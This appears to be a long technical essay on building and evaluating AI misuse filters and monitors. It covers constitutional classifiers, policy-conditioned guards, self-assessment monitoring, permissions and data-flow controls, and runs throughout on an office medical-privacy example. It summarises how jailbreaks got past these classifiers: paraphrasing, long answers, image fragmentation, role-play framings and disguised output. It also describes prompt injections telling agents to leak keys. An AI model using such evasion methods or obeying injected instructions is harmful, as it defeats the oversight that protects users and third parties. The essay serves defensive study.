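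The change still looks reasonable. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, but ordinary research in the riskiest fields is still blocked. A dangerous request would have to pass as a question from a patient, a doctor or a student, which is probably harder while asking for anything useful to a weapons programme. Measuring how much harder would require a miss rate.

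### What OpenAI's Model Spec allows on purpose

Some definitions deliberately let a framing through because their writers decided that the drawbacks of blocking it were too great. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but to help a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for. OpenAI recognises that a thief could use the second answer and considers this "not ideal", but thinks it impractical to withhold all knowledge that might have a bad use. It relies on its usage policies to deal with misuse.

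The document's most important exception of this kind is for material the user supplies. A model should generally agree to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode, format or correct the grammar of such material, even if the result is something it would otherwise refuse to write. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the spreadsheet but refuse to look up the same people's private details.

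This wording comes from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI has updated the document twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* do not concern this exception.

OpenAI gives three reasons for letting models transform material the user already has. The user gains little from the transformation, many other tools can translate or format text, and legitimate uses such as content moderation require a model to handle unpleasant material.

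The exception also has strict limits:

- The model may use only what the user has pasted in or uploaded. It may not fetch forbidden material from a link or a title.
- It may not add forbidden content, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details.
- It may not clarify or correct instructions that are intended for harmful or illicit activities.
- It may never produce sexual content involving minors, even as a translation.
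- The exception covers information only, so a model may not carry out a forbidden action because the user calls it a translation.
- A good cause, such as research, does not entitle the user to any new forbidden material.

These limits cover several framings that get past narrower rules. For example, a user can't get the model to supply a missing component by presenting the request as an edit. The boundary is least clear for grammar corrections, which are allowed, because they often make badly written instructions clearer, and clarifying harmful instructions is not allowed. A filter that applies this exception would need examples of these borderline cases.

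Under OpenAI's exception, many of the translations that Chu and colleagues counted as harmful would be correct behaviour, so GPT-5.2's fairly high rate may reflect OpenAI's policy as well as weaknesses in the model.

OpenAI's first reason depends on the assumption that anyone who has a text knows what is in it. The manager who found a colleague's hospital letter on the printer can't read Polish, so he learns the diagnosis only from the translation. Similarly, someone with 10,000 staff emails may not know who is ill until a model sorts the emails by topic.

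The second reason is stronger. The manager could paste the letter into any online translator, so a block would delay him by about a minute. This argument is fair for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer usually can't know whose letter it is or why someone wants to read it. It applies less well to the emails, because sorting thousands of them takes a capable model, and the manager may not be able to move them out of the company's systems.

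An employer also has duties to its staff that the maker of a general chatbot doesn't have. The administrator could reasonably adopt OpenAI's exception for most documents but exclude anything that appears to contain a colleague's health information. Employees could still have their own hospital letters translated if the filter compares the name on the letter with the user's login.

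## Building a classifier that follows the definition

The comparison of three office rules assumed a perfect filter. The mistakes a real classifier makes depend partly on whether it learned the definition in training or receives it with every request.

### Training on a constitution

Anthropic trains the definition in. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company generates most of the training data from a written constitution:

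1. Researchers list harmful and harmless categories of content. In their published example, on chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Software and language models reword the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or adding known jailbreak techniques, often in combination. Each reworded example keeps its label.
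4. The researchers train one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers, adding a pool of ordinary harmless material to reduce false alarms.
5. They set the blocking thresholds and test the result, partly with red teams, which are people who try to break a system so that its developers can fix it.

A classifier trained on reworded requests learns that a translation of a forbidden request is still forbidden. Rewording can't fill a gap in the constitution, because every harmful example starts from a category listed there. If the office constitution listed only the contents of medical files, rewording would never produce a request for file names that is labeled harmful.

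The harmless categories were essential for catching harmful requests. Including examples generated from them improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. An operator sets the threshold so that the classifier blocks only a small share of harmless requests. If a request for a chemistry lesson and a weapons question get similar scores, a threshold high enough to allow the lesson will also allow the weapons question.

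The harmless list also included crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting, because this classifier was meant to catch only chemical weapons content. The harmless list for an office version would need acceptable requests about the medical folder, such as how much disk space it uses. It would also need improper requests about other subjects, such as a colleague's salary, if another filter handles those.

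Sharma and colleagues got the best classifiers when they started from a model with no safety training. They suspect that safety training gives a model a broader notion of harm, for example that any discussion of explosives is dangerous, and that this interferes with learning a more specific rule. An administrator who adapts an ordinary chat model may have the same problem with medical questions.

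The answer classifier gives a score after each token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Its training minimises

λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that y is 1. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_text, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it helps prevent overfitting. Because BCE compares every estimate with the label of the complete answer, the classifier learns to predict from an answer's opening whether the complete answer will be harmful.

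### What the red teams found

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported methods got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype classifier refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use.

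The version that refused only an extra 0.38% of traffic came later, had a different constitution, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Its 4.4% attack success rate comes from automated jailbreaks, and the red teams in the paper never attacked it. The paper therefore doesn't show that one system had both the low refusal rate and the resistance to thousands of hours of human red teaming.

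False alarms also affect some users more than others, despite the low average. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers did better on such questions.

The highest-scoring attacks mostly relied on getting the model to write very long answers or on paraphrasing a harmful question as an innocuous technical one. Sharma and colleagues think both methods mainly fooled the grader, which awarded points for matching technical details even if a novice couldn't have used them. This is plausible for the long answers, but the paraphrases are harder to dismiss. They resemble the manager's request for file names instead of files, and partial answers can be useful to someone who already knows the rest.

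### A cheaper successor

Adding almost a quarter to the cost of every conversation is expensive for a company with millions of users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs, starting with a version of the older system:

| Design | Running cost (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
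| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's main figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the final design with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction from the older system is about 29-fold. If the older system in this paper used about as much compute as the one in the first paper, the final design adds a little under 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

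Most of the saving comes from a linear probe, the same kind of tool that researchers used to look for harm in a filter's activations. This probe uses activations that the main model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those, the final score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the developers could make the probe sensitive. Combining the probe's score with the classifier's also caught more jailbreaks than either did alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

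The evidence for better security is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The probe also requires access to the main model's activations, so a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't build one.

### Teaching a classifier to read the policy

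The office administrator's rule keeps changing, so retraining the classifier after every edit would be a nuisance. A policy-conditioned classifier such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this retraining because it takes the rule as input.

One reason a policy-conditioned classifier makes mistakes is that it may not rely on the policy much. If most of its training examples come from one policy, it can learn what unsafe content usually looks like and ignore the text it has been given. *SingGuard*, which the Chinese company Ant Group released in June 2026, addresses this by keeping the content fixed and changing the policy. In the office, the fixed request could be a manager asking for the names and dates of the files in the medical folder:

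| Policy given to the classifier | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Forbids disclosing the contents of medical files | Allow |
| Forbids disclosing their contents or listing the files | Block |
| Forbids both, except to managers | Allow |
| Forbids helping anyone learn about a colleague's health | Block |

A classifier that ignores the policy will give the same verdict all four times and be wrong twice. Nothing in the request alone can improve the classifier's score, so training on such examples rewards it only for using the policy.

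SingGuard's developers produced many examples like these. They showed the model the full policy, part of it, a single rule or a reworded version, and they widened rules, narrowed them or added exemptions. A language model also wrote new rules on subjects outside the default policy. After each change, the developers worked out the correct label again and had other models check it. They also varied the titles and numbering so that SingGuard couldn't rely on familiar names. The whole training set contained about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 with images, and more than a million of these included written reasoning.

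SingGuard can give an immediate verdict or go through the policy rule by rule, marking each rule as violated, not violated or not applicable. In a hybrid mode, it starts with a quick verdict and calculates its confidence as

s = p(verdict) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If s is below the operator's chosen threshold, the classifier continues with the rule-by-rule check. A quick verdict can bias the reasoning that follows, because the model may just generate reasons for the verdict it has already given. In the last stage of training, the developers therefore rewarded the final answer and excluded the first token from the update.

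In tests with changed policies, SingGuard's slow mode was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. It was still wrong in about one case in four. An administrator who changes a sentence in her policy should rerun her test requests, since the classifier may not apply the change.

A classifier that follows its policy more closely can also miss harms that a general model would block. SingGuard is trained to return "safe" for risks that the current policy doesn't cover, so it is less likely than a general model to block the list of medical files if the administrator's rule doesn't cover it. She should look for gaps in her rule before switching to a classifier that follows it more closely.

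### Fast classifiers that read labels

Reasoning through a policy takes time. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a much smaller classifier, released in May 2026, that reads a list of labels instead of a policy. The list can include "safe" and "unsafe", 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. GLiGuard processes the labels and the text together and scores every label at once, whereas most large filters write out their verdict token by token.

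On short texts, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter more than 20 times its size. Its accuracy was close to that of the best large filters. On harmful requests, its average F1 was 87.7, against 89.4 for the best competitor, and on harmful answers it was 82.7 against 84.1. (F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a filter has many misses or many false alarms.)

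GLiGuard is less flexible than a policy-conditioned classifier, even though its labels are part of the input. The operator can choose which of the labels to use, and the model was trained for this by randomly removing some of them. But Zaratiana and colleagues leave testing it with other label sets to future work. It probably couldn't apply a rule that depends on whether the rota shows a gap.

The researchers also examined some of GLiGuard's errors. Its misses included harmful requests inside elaborate stories or role-play, harm that the user expressed indirectly, and misinformation requested as an ordinary writing task. It also missed messages that were harmful only in light of earlier conversation that it wasn't given. Its false alarms often involved words like "charge" or "punish" in innocent sentences. This suggests GLiGuard still relies heavily on vocabulary, which would explain both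 kinds of error.

Many of GLiGuard's apparent errors were arguably mistakes in the test data. One test labelled "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe, presumably because of the conversation it came from. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that GLiGuard is better than its scores imply. They may be right, but they don't report how many errors were due to bad labels, and developers reviewing their own model's errors have a reason to judge them leniently.

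GLiGuard can label 11 jailbreak strategies, including role-play. When the researchers added a rule to block every request that gets one of these labels, GLiGuard caught more adversarial requests but also blocked more borderline ones, and its average F1 fell from 87.7 to 87.3. They left the rule out of their default settings. Many people ask for role-play with no harmful goal, so a classifier needs to distinguish a request's goal from its framing.

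### Training on goals and framings separately

A developer can teach this distinction with matched pairs. This is a small example for the office:

| Goal | Plain request | Same request, "to arrange cover" |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why a colleague is away | Block | Block |
| Find out who is free on Tuesday | Allow | Allow |

If the training data contained only the top right and bottom left cells, a classifier could get every example right by blocking any mention of cover. Such a classifier would be useless in practice. When the data includes all four cells, only the goal predicts the verdict.

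Some exceptions make the verdict depend on the reason for a request. For instance, a manager may be allowed to learn which days a colleague is away if the rota shows a gap. The training pairs for this exception should vary what the rota shows rather than what the manager claims, or the classifier will learn to accept the claim as proof.

In *Hiding in Plain Text* (February 2026), Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues built a large dataset of this kind. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. With the bare goals added, the dataset has 6,269 prompts, which form about 87,000 pairs with the same goal and 89,000 with the same framing.

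The researchers used these pairs to train a small network that takes a language model's activations and produces two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The main part of the training penalty is

L = L_pairs + λ₁ · L_overlap + λ₂ · L_rebuild

L_pairs is low when prompts with the same goal have similar goal lists, prompts with the same framing have similar framing lists, and the lists for other prompts differ. L_overlap penalises alignment between the two lists for the same prompt, and L_rebuild penalises the loss of information from the original activations. Training leaves the language model unchanged and takes a few hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters.

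The FrameShield detector compares the framing of a new prompt with that of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its framing is unusual enough. On eight language models, the version that picks the most informative layer was 74–94% accurate on the new dataset. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, was 59–75% accurate. FrameShield's advantage varied from 1 percentage point on Llama 3 to 28 on Qwen2.5.

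Framing and goal were only partly separated. In Llama 3, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, and differences in goal explained 18%. The researchers don't aim for complete separation, because some framings only make sense with certain goals. But with figures this close, it is hard to be sure that FrameShield responds only to framing.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using FrameShield on its own. Its threshold is the 95th percentile for harmless prompts, so it should flag about 5% of them. Anthropic's final system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a hundred times less. FrameShield also detects unusual framings, so it might flag a novelist's elaborate but innocent request, and it would probably miss the manager's plain request for a list of files. For someone building a filter, the method of making pairs may be more useful than the detector.

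### Rewriting the request before judging it

Another approach is to remove a request's unusual form and judge what remains. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues tested this in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (April 2025). A language model rewrites the request as a plain English instruction that states its main intent, and the main model tries to answer that version. If the main model refuses, the user gets the refusal; otherwise, the main model answers the original request.

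They tested the method on GPT-4o with the two attacks that had worked best against it, both of which spread the text of a harmful request over several images. The attacks' success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while the false alarm rate rose from 13% to 17%. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used set of filters, reduced the success rate almost as far, to 7%, but had a false alarm rate of 42%. The false alarm rates were measured on only 90 harmless instructions, encoded in the same two ways.

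The method needs no training data, but it is slow. For every harmless request, the system has to write the plain version, answer it, check that answer for a refusal, and then answer the original. The researchers recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model, so the process could take about three times as much compute as answering the request once.

Rewriting works well when the content is disguised, as it was in these images, but it does little when the request is already plain, such as asking for a list of the files in the medical folder.

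Stated purposes are harder to handle. If the rewriter drops "to arrange cover", it removes a possible lie but also denies an honest manager the exception. If it tries to state the user's intent, it may infer an innocent one, as reasoning models did in assuming that a user might be a student. A cautious operator could run the classifier on both the original and the rewritten request, and send the case to a human reviewer if the results differ.

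### Updating a filter in use

Once a filter is in use, people find requests that its training data didn't include. The security company Sangfor has automated much of the work of responding. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the system, which updates a filter with 1.7 billion parameters:

1. Staff or customers report a new jailbreak technique or a new kind of harm. Software also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that are unlike the training data.
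2. Staff confirm that the filter has a real gap, and provide a description and at least 30 examples.
3. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new kind of harm, the harmless half covers the same subject. Advice on quitting gambling might go with requests for help with gambling, for instance.
4. Other models check the labels, and the system selects examples to correct the filter's current errors.
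5. The system retrains the filter, tests it and either releases it or tries again with more data.

The software in step 1 measures how different a conversation is from the training examples by averaging its distance in meaning from the ten most similar ones. This could reveal a subject that nobody thought to include. It is unlikely to flag the request for file names, which resembles ordinary office traffic, so somebody would have to report it.

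Each update takes 16–24 hours and about two hours of staff time, compared with 40–90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The updated filter also outperformed several filters of up to 9 billion parameters on six new threats, but this mostly shows the value of updating, because the other filters had not had the same training on those threats. It also outperformed another adaptive system, which is a more informative comparison.

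Sangfor's system retrains the filter but doesn't rewrite the company's definition of harm. It comes closest when it writes and saves instructions for checking the labels of new examples. People still decide whether something new counts as harm, and that can be a political decision. One of the six threats was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which many operators wouldn't want to block. Automation makes such decisions quicker to carry out, which is a good reason to record who made each one and why.

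### Using a filter in a new domain

A filter that works well in one setting may not work well in another. As described earlier, Llama Guard 3 did much worse on attacks against agents than on a curated set of violations. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues trained a model to refuse successful attacks, what it learned did not reliably carry over, for example from text to code.

Language can cause the same problem. In tests reported with SingGuard, the open filter WildGuard had an F1 of 77 on one multilingual set of prompts but 55 on another, which contained toxic prompts that people had written in many languages. Some filters that handle requests well do worse on answers. IBM's Granite Guardian averaged 77 on requests and 61 on answers, though the two averages come from different tests.

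A filter can recognise the content in a new domain and still score low because its definition of harm differs from the test's. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored almost zero at detecting pictures of weapons, but its categories may not treat a photograph of a gun as harmful. Before retraining a filter for a new domain, an operator should check whether its definition says what counts as harm there. If it does, a few hundred labelled examples from the operator's own traffic will be a better guide to its performance than a published average.

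### Choosing a method

The right choice depends mainly on how often the policy changes, how long users can wait, what data is available and what kind of request the filter misses.

| Method | Policy changes | Delay | What the operator needs | Misses it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a constitution | Occasional, since each needs retraining | Short | A detailed constitution and the means to train a model | Rewordings of harms on the list |
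| Policy-conditioned classifier | Frequent | Long if it reasons | A written policy and test requests | Gaps that an edit to the policy can close |
| GLiGuard | Rare | Very short | Nothing, if its labels fit | Familiar harms in ordinary wording |
| FrameShield | Any, since it doesn't use the policy | Short | Matched pairs and access to activations | Elaborate framings |
| Rewriting the request | Any | Long | A capable language model | Disguised content |
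| Sangfor's update system | A new threat every few days | Short | At least 30 examples of each new threat | New techniques and new kinds of harm |

A company with millions of users and a fairly stable policy has good reason to train a classifier on a constitution, because training costs little compared with running a slow classifier on every message. If the company controls the main model, it can save more by adding a probe.

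The office administrator, by contrast, has a few hundred requests a day, a rule that keeps changing and almost no examples, and her users can wait a few seconds. A policy-conditioned classifier is the obvious choice, and she can rerun her ten test requests after each edit to the rule. If the rule settles down and the number of requests grows, she could have people correct a sample of the classifier's decisions and train a smaller model on them.

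Her worst misses so far came from gaps in the rule, so she has little reason to add rewriting or a framing detector yet. That would change if employees began hiding requests in images or long stories.

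## Checking answers, conversations and actions

A filter that checks the answer can catch harm that a request filter missed, because reframing a request usually doesn't change the useful part of the answer. A manager who asks for a list of medical files might say he wants to tidy the shared drive or plan cover, but an accurate list would name the same colleagues and clinics either way.

Checking the answer works only if the definition of harm covers it. The administrator's old rule about contents would still let the file list through. Under her new definition, a column of employees' names beside clinic names is easy to recognise as harmful.

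### The answer alone

An attacker can ask the model to disguise its answer, but this often makes the answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured the effect on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right. Under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer, it got 32.3% and 49%, where guessing would get about 25%. The large difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage. Disguise also does little damage when the task is easy. A model that reasons badly about chemistry in code can probably still copy out twelve file names in code.

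Some answers get past an answer filter without any disguise because their meaning depends on the question. Suppose the manager asks how many letters each team member has from a certain clinic, with only the numbers listed, in alphabetical order by name. The answer, "0, 0, 6, 0, 1", contains no names or health information. An answer filter also can't distinguish the manager from other readers, such as the occupational health nurse, who has good reason to ask for the same file list.

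### The request and answer together

The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* first assesses the request by itself, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time together with the request. The researchers used their ordinary request classifier for this without special training, so an operator who already has a good one can try the same.

A classifier that reads both the request and the answer is better at catching fragmented requests, because the model often reassembles the fragments at the start of its answer, and the reassembled text tends to look like the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. It is also better at catching code words, because the request usually explains the code.

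Red teams took 100 hours to find the one jailbreak that got the exchange classifier to allow detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. They found four such jailbreaks against the older pair of separate classifiers, in 27 hours on average. Because these counts are small, they are less convincing than the explanation of why the design should work.

In the office example, an exchange classifier could interpret "0, 0, 6, 0, 1". It would have more trouble when the manager asks who might struggle with a heavy month and receives three names, because the assistant may have taken them from the holiday calendar or from the medical folder, and neither the request nor the answer shows which. The administrator can fix this by attaching a short record to each exchange, listing the user's team, the tools the assistant called, the folders those tools read and any relevant rota entry. The record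 has to come from the company's own systems, since a manager could type anything into the conversation.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Checking answers makes users wait. Suppose the office assistant writes 50 tokens a second, an answer has 500 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds.

| Method | Wait for the first words | What the user can read before a block |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer until it passes | 10.2 seconds | Nothing |
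| Release each batch of 25 tokens after it passes | 0.7 seconds | All earlier batches |
| Release everything at once and stop if a check fails | Almost none | All earlier batches and about 35 more tokens |

Smaller batches shorten the wait, but they require more checks, and a classifier that reacts to a few tokens at a time is easily misled by one alarming word. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this in training by averaging its scores over the last m tokens:

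z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / m

Here zₜ is the score after token t. A single stray high score barely changes the average, but the average also takes several tokens to rise when an answer turns harmful.

Unlike Anthropic's first answer classifier, the probe also learns mainly from the tokens that best reveal the harm. It can therefore confidently score an innocent opening as harmless and change the score later.

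How much a late block matters depends on the harm. The first paragraph of a weapons recipe is of little use without the rest, but the first line of the file list already harms a colleague by connecting them with a clinic. Most of the office assistant's answers are short, so the administrator should hold each one until it passes the check.

### The whole conversation

The manager who asked about taxi receipts, then an address, then a clinic could pass an exchange classifier three times, because it checks each exchange separately. A classifier that checks the whole conversation is more likely to detect what his questions could reveal together.

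Rereading takes more compute as the conversation grows, though. If each exchange has 500 tokens, a separate classifier that rereads the whole conversation after each one will process 105,000 tokens over 20 exchanges, compared with 10,000 if it reads each exchange once.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids most of this extra computation. After Claude replies, the system appends a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so the model only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. This adds less than 2% to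 the compute needed to run the model, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model with written instructions. Anthropic relies on it because people can't read all of its millions of conversations to find out which are harmful. The figures therefore measure agreement between two classifiers, and the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment catches could be quite different.

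Suppose the stronger classifier flags 500 of 100,000 conversations, all correctly. Self-assessment flags 390 of those 500 and 995 (1%) of the rest. Suppose also that the stronger classifier missed another 500 harmful conversations. Self-assessment may have flagged none of these or all of them, so it caught between 39% and 89% of the 1,000 harmful conversations. If it flagged all of them, about half of its 995 apparent false alarms were correct.

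This uncertainty matters most for harmless-looking framings, because a framing that gets past one language model may well get past another. The two classifiers may also resemble each other because of how Anthropic trained self-assessment. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that a later stage of training rewarded priority scores close to that model's. If the stronger classifier in the comparison was the same model or a similar one, some of the agreement comes from training Claude to imitate Mythos Preview.

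凤凰网 also describes a result that is more encouraging for anyone worried about narrow definitions. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, the model still flagged conversations of the missing kind almost as often. It seems to apply a general understanding of harm as well as the categories it was trained on. Across four models, the share flagged at the same false alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

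O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model is checking its own work. A small separate classifier may understand less, but it has not been influenced by whatever led the main model to answer. If the main model accepted that the manager was arranging cover, it may still accept this when it checks its answer. The objection is fair, though Yong and Bach's results suggest that asking the model directly about safety can undo some of the persuasion. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's reasoning can't override.

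### Flagging afterwards instead of blocking

Self-assessment works badly as an immediate block. In a test reported by 凤凰网, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker learns which wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background and groups the flags by customer every night. It refers accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety staff.

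The same detector can be poor at blocking a persistent attacker but good at flagging one. Suppose it detects each harmful attempt with a probability of 78%, independently of the others. If the system blocks the attempts it detects, an attacker who makes five has a 71% chance (1 − 0.78⁵) of getting at least one through. If the system only records flags, the chance that at least one of the five is flagged is 99.9% (1 − 0.22⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, since a wording that fools the detector once will probably fool it again. Both figures are therefore too high, but the contrast between blocking and flagging remains.

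According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one case a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

The drawback of background checks is that they run after the answer has gone out. If the office assistant gives a manager the file list and flags the conversation that night, the administrator can discipline the manager but can't undo the disclosure. Background checks suit harms that build up over many requests. When a single answer does the harm, they mainly help find gaps in the block.

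### Many conversations by one user

If the manager starts a new conversation for each question, even a classifier that rereads whole conversations won't connect the questions, so someone has to keep records across conversations to catch him. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same argument about serious misuse, which can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

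Keeping records caused a dispute between Anthropic and its business customers. Many had agreements under which the company kept none of their prompts or answers. In June 2026, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models and began storing the data for 30 days. Banks, hospitals and law firms found the change hard to accept because their conversations can contain information they aren't allowed to share with outsiders.

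Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026, is its answer:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or stolen login details. On some cloud platforms, the cloud provider runs the analysis.
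3. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team looks up the conversations concerned, decides what happened and, as Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, explains, reports back to Anthropic.

Pogorelec adds that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations, and that neither company uses them for training. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that OpenAI announced a system with a similar purpose, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026.

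The arrangement lets a company have its traffic monitored without the provider's staff reading it. The customer's reviewers also know things that Anthropic doesn't, such as who is authorised to test the company's systems. But the arrangement depends on the customer wanting to find misuse, and a company whose managers approve of what an agent is doing has little reason to report it. Employees gain no privacy from their employer, and Anthropic's announcement includes no figures on how much misuse the system detects.

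Enterprise Frontier Safeguards probably wouldn't flag the office manager, because piecing together a colleague's illness is unlike the cyber and biological work it screens for, so the administrator would need her own records. Anthropic suggests that companies building on its models store an ID with every request and hash any user ID they pass on. A hash turns each ID into a code that stays the same across requests without revealing whose it is.

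A reviewer can't read everything in such records. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a technique, presented as early research, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries to reveal patterns across many of them. In the office example, a summary of the first conversation that said only "Helped with expenses" would be inadequate. It would have to mention whose taxi receipts the manager looked at, because only that detail connects the conversation to the clinic.

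It may be better to keep a list of the colleagues each user has asked about and the kinds of information the user received. When a manager has collected a colleague's travel records and looked up a medical address, the filter can apply the definition to all of this information together. The list would itself reveal a good deal about people's health, so the administrator should delete entries after about a month and let only the occupational health nurse read it.

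### Permissions and data-flow checks

All of these checks require a classifier to interpret language that people can influence. If an assistant uses tools, its operator can add checks that don't depend on how anyone describes the task.

The office assistant can list the medical folder for a manager only because it has more access than he does. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The usual remedy is to run each tool with the permissions of the person asking. When the manager requests the file list, the assistant calls the tool under his login and the file system denies access, whatever reason he gives, if any. The permissions encode the facts that *Owner-Harm* found missing from content-only filters, such as whom the organisation trusts.

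Permissions can also be more detailed. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) describes Progent, a system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against fixed rules. On the AgentDojo prompt injection test, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, but agents under attack completed more of their tasks (61.3%, up from 54.0%), presumably because fewer of them were diverted.

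Permissions can be defined too narrowly, like any other rule. If the administrator restricts the tool that opens files but forgets the one that lists them, she repeats her original mistake.

Data-flow checks are less sensitive to such omissions because they attach the restriction to the data. In the office, everything the assistant reads from the medical folder, including file names and dates, would get the label "occupational health only". Anything the assistant derives from labelled data, such as a summary, a translation or a risk score from 1 to 5, keeps the label. Before the assistant sends an answer, software compares the label with the user's login.

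In CaMeL, a research system, one part writes the agent's plan, and untrusted text that the agent reads later can't change it. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its developers also proved that it has certain security properties.

Labels also spread to harmless results. The total size of the medical folder is derived from labelled data, so the technician who asks about disk space gets no answer until the administrator writes an exception. Labels don't cover information that comes from outside the folder, such as taxi receipts.

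*PrivacyPeek* recommended limiting what tools return, which can spare the administrator many exceptions. She could give the assistant one tool that returns only the folder's total size, and another that takes a name and returns the days of absence and the duties that person can't perform. The assistant would then never receive a diagnosis, so it couldn't disclose one by accident or under pressure.

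### A guard, a sandbox and 14 runs

In November 2026, Singh and Srinivasa tested such controls in combination by having a coding agent do small tasks on a software project. The agent used an open model on a local computer. The attack tasks contained prompt injections that told the agent, for instance, to send out a secret key or change a protected file. The researchers judged harm by what had arrived or changed, not by the controls' logs.

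They compared five set-ups. The guard checks each proposed tool call, including where it would send data. The sandbox blocks all network access and makes protected files read-only. The sandbox also stops legitimate uploads, so two of the set-ups add a delivery service outside it that sends whatever the guard approves. The last set-up also searches outgoing messages for complete lines from files that contain secrets.

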